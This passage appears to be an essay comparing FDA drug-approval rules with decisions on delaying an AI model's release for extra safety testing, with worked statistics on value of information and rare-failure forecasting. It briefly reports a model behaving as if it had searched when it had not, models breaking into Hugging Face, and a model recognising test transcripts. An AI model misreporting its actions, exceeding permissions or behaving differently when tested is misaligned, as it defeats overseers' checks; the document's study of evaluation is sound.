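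In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was poor. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. After reading a British report of nerve damage in patients, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, though she had no evidence that it harmed babies. Late in 1961, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children, mostly outside the United States.

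Kelsey's request resembled the evaluator's. She had noticed one problem that raised a question about another, and the company couldn't answer it. But her case is famous because she was right, and hardly anyone remembers a reviewer who delayed a harmless drug by asking an equally good question.

In 1962, Congress reversed the default, so a company now can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect the company claims. The law defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies that would allow qualified experts to conclude that the drug works. Since 1997, the FDA has been able to accept one such study if other evidence confirms it. The FDA must also refuse a drug if it has too little information to decide whether the drug is safe, so an open question about safety counts against the company before approval.

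The company bears the burden of persuasion, but the FDA must explain a refusal. When it refuses an application, it sends the company a letter describing the specific deficiencies it has found and, where possible, recommending how to correct them.

Companies also have some protection if the FDA changes its mind late. They can meet the FDA before their largest trials to agree on the design. If a company then runs the trials as agreed, the FDA presumes that their design and aims are good enough for approval, unless there is "a significant scientific development". A similar rule would protect the product lead. If the evaluator had agreed to a four-hour test plan, she would need to point to something new to justify more testing. OpenAI's bad results for GPT-6.1 Astra might qualify if they came after the agreement.

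Congress lets the FDA request only the minimum information it needs to decide on a medical device, and the agency must consider the least burdensome way for the company to provide it. The company still has to meet the same standard. Under such a rule, the product lead could accept the evaluator's question but ask whether 50 long runs would do instead of 200. Fifty runs would have more than a 90% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in twenty runs, but about a 95% chance of missing one that occurs once in a thousand, so the evaluator would have to decide which of these she was looking for.

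### Approval before the final answer

Patients with serious diseases may not be able to wait for confirmation that a drug benefits them. Under *accelerated approval*, which the FDA introduced in 1992, the company shows that a drug affects something "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. For example, a cancer drug might shrink tumours before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The FDA can then approve the drug while the company runs a further trial to confirm the benefit.

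Accelerated approval only works if the company finishes the confirmatory trial and the FDA can act on a bad result. In 2011, the FDA granted it to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena the next year, but the company resisted, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Although the company was still formally responsible for proving that Makena worked, in practice the FDA had to build a case for removing it.

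Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval, companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) examined 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs with accelerated approval had later safety problems at about 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. The FDA may still have been right to approve them early, because patients with few other options may reasonably accept more risk.

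An AI company would be doing something similar if it released the evaluator's model with no limit on session length while she ran her long tests. The history of Makena suggests the company should start those tests before the release and agree in advance which result would lead to a limit. Otherwise she may have to argue for one after customers have come to depend on the model.

### What happens when a review deadline approaches

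In the 1980s, patients and drug companies complained that the FDA took too long. Congress responded in 1992 with a law under which companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA commits to deadlines. By 2008, it was promising to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for drugs that could offer a major improvement. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Since 2012, the review period for most new kinds of drug has started only after a 60-day check of the application.

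The FDA can meet a deadline by refusing a drug, and a missed deadline doesn't put the drug on sale. But a late decision hurts the agency's record and could put its fees at risk, so reviewers have a reason to finish on time.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect of this pressure in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, comparing drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. Both estimates were very uncertain. The true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

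The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" of them too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after corrections, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The link remained, but the ratio between the two rates fell from nearly five to three. The corrected percentages represent roughly 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors in the data could easily matter.

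In a larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first found that the deadlines clearly changed the timing of decisions. Under a six-month deadline, a drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month its chances had fallen to about a twelfth of the sixth-month level. Approvals didn't bunch this way before the deadlines.

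Carpenter and colleagues then compared 337 drugs, accounting for the disease each one treated, how new the drug was and how much experience the company had. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning. The researchers suspect that a rushed FDA spends too little time at the end of a review on the label and on plans for managing a drug's risks.

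One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may reach the deadline more often and cause more problems later, however carefully the FDA examines them. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 analysis left out obvious factors of this kind and contained several clear errors in its data. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval near the deadline and later problems. Nardinelli had also taken part in the FDA's response to the 2008 article, so neither side of this argument is neutral.

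Later evidence partly supports both sides. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* also found that drugs approved near a deadline had safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of others. But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest, which suggests that speed itself is not the danger. Those drugs were probably the easy cases.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) offers a better way to separate the effects of hurry from those of difficulty. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, although no rule requires it. About a fifth come in December, more than twice what an even spread would give, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). The drugs approved in these surges later caused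 more hospitalisations and deaths, and the most rushed ones did worst. There is no obvious reason for difficult drugs to pile up just before a holiday, so hurry probably causes some of the harm, though how much is still uncertain.

For an AI company, the lesson applies mainly to the last days before a launch. A quick review may be adequate for a model that raises no new questions. Rushing is riskier when an evaluator asks for more time, because she still has a question to answer and everyone already has a launch date in mind.

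### What patients lose when the FDA waits

Soon after the 1962 law, researchers began studying the opposite mistake, which is delaying useful drugs. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that British patients had received several useful drugs years before Americans did. People began to call this delay the "drug lag".

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman made the strongest case against the law. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since 1962. Peltzman used the pre-1962 relationship between drug sales and new drugs to estimate how many there would have been without the law, and attributed the shortfall to its requirements. He estimated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones.

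Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. Perhaps researchers had already made the easier discoveries, or had become more cautious after thalidomide. The number of drugs is also a poor measure of how much patients lost, since some of the missing ones may have been minor variations on existing medicines.

In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing research in the United States and Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something other than American law must have caused much of the decline, but the steeper American fall suggests that regulation made it worse. This explanation seems more believable than Peltzman's attribution of the whole decline to a single law, although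 Britain also tightened its drug rules in those years.

The drug lag has since largely disappeared in its original form, partly because reviews got faster, and by the 2010s many new drugs reached American patients before European ones. But drugs that no company develops because the trials would cost too much don't show up in a comparison between countries. Faster reviews also don't shorten the years of trials before a company applies, which account for much of the delay.

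Some economists think the FDA is still too cautious. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA has an incentive to delay because few people notice the patients who die waiting for a good drug, the "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, also attributes the FDA's caution to fear of criticism. This account of the agency's incentives is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the FDA's standard is too strict. That requires comparing the harm from delaying good drugs with the harm from approving bad ones.

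### How the disease can set the standard

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, make this comparison for 25 of the deadliest diseases. They begin with the usual rule for a drug trial, which gives a drug that does nothing a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Lowering that chance keeps out more of these drugs, but a trial of the same size then rejects more drugs that work.

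As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose companies test 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 that work, in trials just large enough to detect 90% of the working ones at the usual standard.

| Chance that a useless drug passes | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 13 | about 155 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 100 |
| 25% | 250 | about 5 |

Relaxing the standard from 2.5% to 25% saves about 95 working drugs and lets in 225 useless ones. The change is worthwhile if losing a working drug is at least 2.4 times as bad as approving a useless one. Tightening the standard from 2.5% to 1.3% keeps out 12 useless drugs but loses about 55 working ones, so it is worthwhile only if approving a useless drug is at least 4.6 times as bad as losing a working one.

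Isakov and colleagues use American data on the death and disability each disease causes to estimate the harm of approving a useless drug and of rejecting a working one. They then choose the standard with the lowest expected harm. Pancreatic cancer usually kills quickly, and they treat it as having no existing therapy, so missing out on a working drug harms a patient much more than the side effects of a useless one. The best standard for this disease would let a useless drug pass between 23.9% and 27.8% of the time, roughly ten times the usual rate.

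Prostate cancer is less deadly, so patients lose less if a working drug is delayed, and the side effects of a useless one matter more by comparison. The best figure for prostate cancer is between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the usual rule. FEE and the Mercatus Center cite a 2015 version of this analysis while arguing that the FDA is too cautious. The analysis supports them on pancreatic cancer but suggests that the FDA isn't cautious enough on prostate cancer.

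The percentages depend on how one weighs side effects against lost years of life and on how many of the tested drugs work. But if a useless cancer drug had a one-in-four chance of approval, companies would have good reason to test more doubtful drugs, and the relaxed standard would then let in more useless ones than the calculation allowed for. Still, people using the method must state how bad they think each mistake is before they argue about the standard of evidence.

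The FDA has also published draft guidance on trials that formally use what researchers already know about a drug. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) approves of how the FDA describes this knowledge, as information from before the study, because many people think of it as a personal belief. An evaluator could use results from an older model in the same way, provided she explained how similar the two models are.

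### How much of this fits an AI release

A drug trial has a fixed plan and a defined result, such as whether patients are alive after a year. The evaluator can design a similar test for her question by counting the runs in which the model exceeds its permissions. Designing one for misuse is much harder, because criminals can change their methods once they learn how a safeguard works. Bacteria also become resistant to drugs, but usually more slowly.

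AI models change much more often than drugs do, so the equivalent of a full drug trial for every new version would be impractical. The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices, including those that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device and, if the FDA approves the plan, make those changes without a new application. An AI company could similarly agree in advance which updates need only a short comparison with the previous model and which need new long runs.

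Competition is a bigger difference. If the FDA delays one company's drug, a rival can't use the time to sell an untested version, because it needs approval too. An AI company can copy the FDA's paperwork on its own, but if it voluntarily holds back a model, it has no assurance that rivals won't release untested models in the meantime. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules make allowances for what rivals do.

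Setting the standard by the severity of the disease also transfers badly to AI models. A patient with pancreatic cancer who takes an unproven drug accepts the risk in return for a chance of living longer. But an AI agent may harm someone who has no connection to the customer benefiting from it, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The person harmed hasn't agreed to the risk, however much the customer wants the model.

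Still, a single company could adopt several of the FDA's procedures now. It could list the grounds on which an evaluator may delay a release, including the absence of evidence about a common use. It could require the evaluator to explain the delay in writing and, once the launch team has responded, to reply by a deadline. The research on deadlines suggests that the company should be careful about what happens if the evaluator misses it. If the model is then released automatically, the launch team benefits from a slow reply, and the evaluator will be under pressure to approve the model at the last minute.

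AI developers could also borrow from the FDA's reporting rules. During a trial, a company must report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction within seven days if it suspects the drug caused it, and other serious and unexpected suspected reactions within fifteen. It doesn't have to admit that the drug was responsible. A developer that released a model limited to four-hour runs could ask customers for similar reports whenever the model exceeded its permissions. But the developer would learn little from those reports about how the model behaves on the third day of a run, because no customer could run it for that long.

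## Can anyone show in advance what further evaluation would find?

Nobody can say what a test will find before running it, but the evaluator can still argue for her three weeks by estimating how likely the long runs are to change the company's decision, and how much better the new decision would be. A couple who pay for a survey of an old house reason in the same way. They don't know whether the surveyor will find damp, but they know that old houses often have it, that it is expensive to fix, and that they would offer less if he found some.

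### What a test is worth before anyone runs it

The *value of information* is how much someone expects running a test first to improve a decision. To calculate it, the company works out the average loss from its best decision without the test, then subtracts the average loss if it could act on the result. Waiting is a mistake if the test and the delay would cause a greater loss than this difference.

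Suppose there is a 5% chance that the evaluator's model has a serious flaw. Releasing it with the flaw would do 400 units of harm, where a unit is any fixed sum of money. A repair costs 40 units and removes the flaw. Releasing now therefore costs 20 units on average (5% of 400), while repairing the model without testing it would cost 40, so a company that can't test should release.

The test catches the flaw 60% of the time if it is there, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time if it isn't. The company repairs the model after an alarm and otherwise releases it. The chance that the model has the flaw and the test misses it is 2%, which adds 8 units to the expected loss. The chance of an alarm, true or false, is 7.75%, and the repairs add another 3.1 units. Testing first therefore reduces the expected loss from 20 units to 11.1, so the delay is worthwhile if the loss it causes is less than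 8.9 units.

In this example, the company should repair the model after an alarm, even though most alarms are false. An alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to only about 39%, so the product lead could truthfully say that the model is probably fine. But a 39% chance of losing 400 units is much worse than a certain loss of 40 units on the repair.

The answer changes a lot with the estimates:

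| Chance of a flaw | Chance that the test catches it | Average cost of releasing now | Average cost of testing first | Most the delay can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 20 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 20% | 20 | 18.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 60% | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 100%, with no false alarms | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The last row is useful to the product lead because it shows that if the loss from a three-week delay would exceed 18 units, even a perfect test for this flaw could not justify the delay.

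If the chance of a flaw falls below about 0.9%, the test in the example becomes worthless. Nearly every alarm would then be false, so the company would do better to ignore an alarm than to pay for a repair. A test has no value if the company would make the same decision whatever the result. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove more generally that a firm gains nothing from an evaluation, and loses what it cost, if it can't change its repairs in response to the findings.

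So the evaluator has to say what the company would do if her runs went badly. It could change the terms of the release rather than cancel it, as happened after the extra weeks of testing on Astra. But if the chief executive has decided to launch on Tuesday with no limits whatever happens, the product lead can correctly call the long runs a waste of time, though only because the company would ignore the results.

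### How much a clean result would prove

If all the long runs go well, statisticians can use the *rule of three* to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, one can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. This is because, if each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to about 5% when *np* is 3.

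A model that passes 3,000 trials without a failure could therefore still fail once in every 1,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. After the evaluator's 200 failure-free runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

The same calculation shows which failures a batch of runs is likely to catch:

| How often the model fails | Chance that 200 runs catch it | Chance that 3,000 runs catch it |
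|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 runs | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Once in 100 runs | 87% | Almost 100% |
| Once in 1,000 runs | 18% | 95% |
| Once in 10,000 runs | 2% | 26% |

If she is worried about a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, her test is therefore slightly worse than the one worth 1.7 units in the worked example. She would need about 920 runs to have a 60% chance of catching the failure. More computers would let her finish those runs in the same three weeks, so enlarging the test may be cheaper than lengthening the delay.

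Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a company that applied this arithmetic to the software that shut down its nuclear reactor in an emergency. To be 99% confident that the software would fail less than once in 1,000 emergencies, the company needed 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. The company and the regulator had agreed that the simulator could produce emergencies statistically like those the reactor would face.

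The rule of three only applies to uses that resemble the trials, so that resemblance matters as much as the number of tests. Some uncertainty remains even when the trials resemble actual use. Littlewood and Wright warn against treating 99% confidence as near certainty, because in the remaining 1% of cases the failure rate could be far above the target.

### Where the estimates could come from

The evaluator needs some basis for her 5%, and the company's own record of late and outside testing is a good place to start. She could count how many earlier models went through extra tests after passing the planned ones, and how often the company changed something as a result. If it changed something for three models out of fifteen, she could start from 20%. She should probably go lower if the company gave extra tests mainly to models it was already worried about.

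Such records will be short. If extra testing of twelve earlier models found nothing serious, the chance of a serious finding on the next model could still be as high as 22%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. That figure assumes the next model resembles the last twelve, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the one before.

She can also list the areas where the company knows a failure would be serious and mark those that no test covers. Results from nearby tests may help her estimate the chance of a flaw there. She could spend an afternoon looking through the four-hour tests for minor slips, such as the model asking for access it didn't need. If these are more common in the fourth hour than in the first, she has a better reason to worry about the third day. If they aren't, she should lower her estimate.

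OpenAI has tried to forecast misbehaviour more systematically. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's last reply, and have the new model write its own. Automated graders then count how often the new model misbehaves. The researchers treat this rate as a forecast, and after the release they use the same graders to measure how often the model actually misbehaved.

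The researchers tested the simulation on several models from the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehaviour. When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. A harder test was whether it could beat the assumption that a new model will behave like the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better overall. Of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, it was closer in 8. The previous model's record is therefore a reasonable first estimate, and the simulation helps most when behaviour has changed.

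The biggest error involved GPT-5.4, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it happened in 35.2, about 21 times as often. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculate that without those differences, their worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

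An outside evaluator can't see users' private conversations with a company's models, but could use a public collection instead. Researchers who tried this with WildChat, a set of chats from 2023 and 2024, correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. That is better than chance, but probably not by enough to persuade a product lead to delay a release.

This method would not directly answer the question about day three, because it produces only one new reply in each conversation. Agents are also harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another AI model to imitate the tools. When a third model was shown a real session and a simulated one, it misidentified the real one almost half the time. The evaluator could therefore plausibly build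 realistic tasks without giving an unreleased model access to live systems, but the company would still have to let those tasks run for days.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are so rare that no practical test would show one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate how likely such failures are from tests that the model passes. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

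Jones and colleagues start from the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. A request for instructions to make a poison may get a refusal 999 times and useful instructions once. They call this one-in-a-thousand chance the request's elicitation probability. In an ordinary test, the request is made once and would probably be recorded as a pass. Measuring the probability shows how close the request came to working.

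They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as they try more requests. The most dangerous request in a thousand is usually worse than the most dangerous in a hundred. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). For many kinds of data, the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a much larger number of requests.

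In one set of forecasts, researchers used 900 requests to predict how likely the most dangerous of 90,000 requests was to produce a harmful response. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their forecasts of the worst request, including some based on only 100 requests, 72% were that close. The forecasts underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

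A forecast that is off by a factor of ten may still be accurate enough for a decision. If a delay would be worthwhile at any failure rate above one in a million, a forecast of one in ten thousand justifies it even if the forecast is ten times too high. A low failure rate can also matter when there are many requests. If customers send 100,000 requests and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 63%.

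The main weakness is that Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets of requests from the same source. They extended their forecasts to at most 1,000 times as many requests, and they didn't study users who change their approach after a refusal, as a criminal would. Time is a further problem for the evaluator, because each attempt takes up to three days. But she could borrow the idea of learning from passes by recording near misses, such as runs in which the model tried to use a forbidden password and a safeguard stopped it.

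Other researchers estimate how often rare failures occur by making them more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling replies from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then correcting for how much more likely that version was than the original to produce each reply. This takes far fewer samples than querying the original model repeatedly, provided the unsafe version fails in the same ways. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often each of twelve models uses extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the model and the kind of prompt, so a company shouldn't assume that a rate measured on one model applies to the next.

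### Deciding when to stop

The product lead said someone could ask for three more weeks to test any model. A *stopping rule*, which sets in advance the result that will end testing, partly addresses this problem. Software engineers have used such rules for decades.

In 1988, Colin Mallows and Siddhartha Dalal, one of the statisticians who studied the O-ring records, published a rule for deciding when to stop testing software for ordinary bugs. The rule weighs the cost of another day of testing, including what the company loses by delaying release, against the savings from finding bugs before customers do. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a note with the same title as their article, gives a simulated example in which a day of testing costs as much as the company saves by finding five bugs early, so testing is worth continuing as long as it finds more than five bugs a day.

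The number of bugs found each day falls as fewer remain. If *f* is the daily cost of testing, *c* the saving from each bug found early, and *μ* the rate at which testers discover each remaining bug, the best time to stop is when about *f*/(*cμ*) bugs are left. In the example, this happens after 82 days, when the testers have found 989 bugs and an estimated 261 remain. If each bug found early saved five times as much, it would be best to test for about twice as long, leaving around 50 bugs.

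A company following this rule knowingly ships software with hundreds of bugs, because finding the rest would cost more than it saved. That is sensible for ordinary bugs but much less so when one of them could do enormous harm. The rule also assumes that testers find many bugs, each independently of the others. Dalal and Mallows (1990) point out that their original rule requires knowing how quickly testers find faults. The evaluator can't estimate that rate because she has found no failures.

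Checking results as they arrive can also mislead a tester. Suppose she compares two equally good models and stops as soon as the difference looks statistically significant. If she checks up to five times, using a test meant to be wrong 5% of the time, she will wrongly declare a difference about 14% of the time. *Sequential testing* corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to test results from 206 AI models that work with images and text. A tester can stop when a model has clearly passed or failed a threshold, when a useful difference has become unlikely, or when more data would hardly improve the estimate. Testers could skip 80% of the tests if they accepted a margin of error of 2.5 points, or 44% if they continued until extra tests added little.

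*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a program that stops testing a model once its estimate of the model's success rate is precise enough. In nine trial settings, the program would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned tests and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

These impressive savings come from measuring ordinary performance. A margin of 2.5 percentage points is 25 failures in every 1,000 runs, which is far too coarse for the failures that worry the evaluator. Pilditch recognises that a long series of identical results can look more conclusive than it is, so when a success rate is below 1%, the program treats its estimate as five times less precise and tests for longer. None of the nine settings had a rate that low, so he checked this feature separately. The savings may help the evaluator most by freeing computers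 for her long runs, if the company can cut most of its routine tests without losing much.

A simpler rule would suit her better. NIST, the American standards agency, suggests stopping at the first failure, or once the tester is 95% confident that the software passes more than 98% of the time. Meeting the second condition takes 149 runs without a failure, so her batch of two hundred would be enough.

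The company should also agree in advance what happens after a failure and a repair. For the reactor software, some people proposed repeating the original test. Littlewood and Wright object that this ignores the failure as evidence against the software. By their calculation, if the software fails on the 1,000th trial, the repaired version should pass 5,635 more, instead of the original 4,602. (Their method needs one trial fewer than the standard method.) If it fails only on the last trial, 2,033 more are enough. They add that even bad software will pass a fixed test if someone repeats it often enough. A launch team that reruns the long tests until it gets a clean batch would be making this mistake, as would an evaluator who keeps extending them until something odd turns up.

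### An agent that changed less often than its test results

Zhang and Esposito studied how the recruitment firm micro1 used regular evaluations of its AI agent, which interviews job candidates by video. From March to August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one batch every two weeks. Over the same five months, the firm changed the agent's behaviour in production only three times.

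The firm therefore seems to have lacked repairs more than information. Zhang and Esposito caution that the record would look the same if the firm had preferred to group its changes into a few releases. But if a company already has a queue of unrepaired faults, it may just add another finding to the queue. The evaluator's proposed four-hour limit on sessions has an advantage here, because the company can probably impose it much sooner than it can retrain the model.

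The reviewers also scored a version of the agent that the firm was still testing. Between May and the end of June, its average overall rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, but its scores on a technical checklist barely changed, so the checklist didn't cover whatever bothered the reviewers. The faulty version never reached ordinary candidates, though nobody recorded whether the ratings were the reason. The outcome was better than in the case of GPT-4o, where no measurement matched the testers' unease either.

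Evaluation results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether the agent had changed as much as it did in the firm's largest update. This estimate is very rough, and the true figure could be anywhere from one to 21 weeks. A model the developer keeps fixed may change less, but the tasks customers give it will still change.

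### What the estimates can hide

All of these methods work less well if a model can detect that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. This doesn't show that the model behaves better when tested, but if it does, a test meant to catch 60% of flaws might catch far fewer, and clean results would look just as reassuring. Simulated conversations were much harder to distinguish from real ones, which is a good reason to base the long runs on customers' actual work.

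Estimates also leave out failures that nobody has thought of. The evaluator's 5% covers a model that exceeds its permissions, not one that does something else harmful on the third day. Someone who reads the transcripts might notice the other problem, so the runs could be worth more than she calculates. Williams and colleagues looked back at GPT-5.1, the first model to use its browser as a calculator, and concluded that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found this behavior before release. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about. They also acknowledge that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

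The 5% may be little more than a guess. NIST warns that an "unscrupulous experimenter" could start from a belief so extreme that no realistic amount of testing would change the conclusion. Honest people have a milder version of this problem. The evaluator wants the test and will tend to overestimate the chance of a flaw, while the product lead has an incentive to doubt that the test would catch it.

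It helps to work out how likely a flaw must be for the test to be worthwhile. If the delay in the worked example means a loss of 3 units, that threshold is about 2.3%. An evaluator who puts the chance at 10% and a product lead who puts it at 3% can then agree to run the test without settling who is right. If the product lead puts it at 1%, they at least know they need to settle whether the chance is above 2.3%.

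People can disagree about the results as well. Two of micro1's reviewers gave the same batches scores that differed by 0.79 standard deviations on average. When the stricter one joined, the agent's average score stopped rising even though the agent was improving. If the evaluator compares the new model with the old one, the same people should grade both.

### A one-page request for more time

The evaluator could make her case on one page, much as American courts ask for a sworn statement from a party that needs more time. The figures here are invented, but a company could reasonably ask for each entry.

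| What she should state | What she might write |
|---|---|
| The question | Does the model keep to its permissions after four hours? Customers will run it for days. |
| The test | 200 runs of up to three days, on tasks based on customers' work |
| Why it takes three weeks | One week to build the tasks, one for the runs, and one to read the transcripts |
| The chance of a serious finding | Between 2% and 10%, judging by extra tests of earlier agents |
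| What the test would catch | Almost any failure that occurs once in 20 runs, but only about 18% of those that occur once in 1,000 |
| What the company would do | Limit sessions to four hours after a serious failure; release without a limit if there is none |
| When the test ends | At the first confirmed serious failure, after 200 clean runs, or after 21 days, whichever comes first |
| What could go ahead now | A release limited to four-hour sessions |
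| Who made the estimates | The evaluator, with a check by someone outside both her team and the launch team |

The company shouldn't ask her for a single probability. Her range is wide because the evidence is thin, and giving a more precise figure would be less honest. She also shouldn't have to estimate what the delay would cost, since the launch team knows far more about that.

The product lead may find the three-week estimate easiest to challenge. If engineers can build the tasks in two days and the company has enough computers to do all the runs at once, she might need only ten days.

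Someone should keep the page after the decision. Williams and colleagues could judge how accurate their forecasts were because they recorded them before looking at the real figures. If the company keeps the forecast made with every request for more time, including requests it refuses, the next evaluator will have a better basis for her estimate than a range from 2% to 10%.

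## Should waiting need less evidence than going ahead?

People who favour caution often think a company needs good evidence to release a model but only a suspicion to delay it. They are usually right about short delays, but each case depends on what would be lost by waiting and how much harm the delay could prevent.

Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *s* the chance that the extra test finds it, *L* the harm the company avoids by finding it in time, and *W* the total cost of the delay. Leaving out false alarms and repairs, which the earlier worked example included, waiting pays when

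*p* × *s* × *L* > *W*

In that example, the test caught 60% of flaws and a flawed release did 400 units of harm. The table shows how likely a flaw must be before a delay is worthwhile, with that test and with a weaker one.

| Cost of the delay | Test catches 60% of flaws | Test catches 20% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 8 units | 3.3% | 10% |
| 60 units | 25% | 75% |

So if the evaluator puts the chance of a flaw at 1%, she can justify a delay that loses 2 units but not one that loses 8. A 1% chance isn't strong evidence of danger, but she still needs some reason to think the chance is 1% rather than 0.01%.

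A short hold therefore needs little evidence, much less than a long one would need for the same possible harm. If the harm were a hundred times greater, a suspicion of 0.25% would justify even the 60-unit delay. So people who fear a catastrophe can ask for very long delays without being inconsistent. Lifland, for instance, thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risks from AI very small. He and the product lead could both accept the condition while disagreeing about nearly every number in it.

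Whether a delay is justified depends on whether the company has a less costly alternative. In the earlier example, the company could repair the model without testing it, at a cost of 40 units, so it should never accept a delay that costs 60. Similarly, if limiting sessions to four hours removes the danger and costs 5 units, the company shouldn't hold back the whole release at a cost of 8.

### Why one threshold is enough

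Once the company has counted the costs on both sides, a single threshold separates waiting from releasing. The threshold is 3.3% for a delay that costs 8 units. It already favours waiting, because the harm of 400 units is so much larger than the cost of the delay. If the chief executive then halves the threshold for safety, he counts the same harm twice. If he doubles it because the launch is important, he counts the lost sales twice. If he thinks the threshold is wrong, he should look for the mistake in his estimates.

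A separate burden of justification still matters when evidence is missing. If nobody can tell whether the chance of a flaw is 1% or 10%, the condition cannot be used to decide whether an 8-unit delay is justified, so the company follows its default.

Who holds the evidence also matters. The launch team has the sales forecasts, and if it never has to show them, it can end the discussion by claiming that a three-week delay would cost 60 units. The evaluator knows her test better than anyone else involved, so she could just as easily exaggerate what it would catch.

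### What a delay costs

During a delay, customers go without the new model's improvements over the one they already have. Amodei hopes AI will bring enormous benefits in medicine, science and reducing poverty. Holding back one model for three weeks would postpone such benefits by a few weeks at most, and probably less, because researchers can keep working with the older model.

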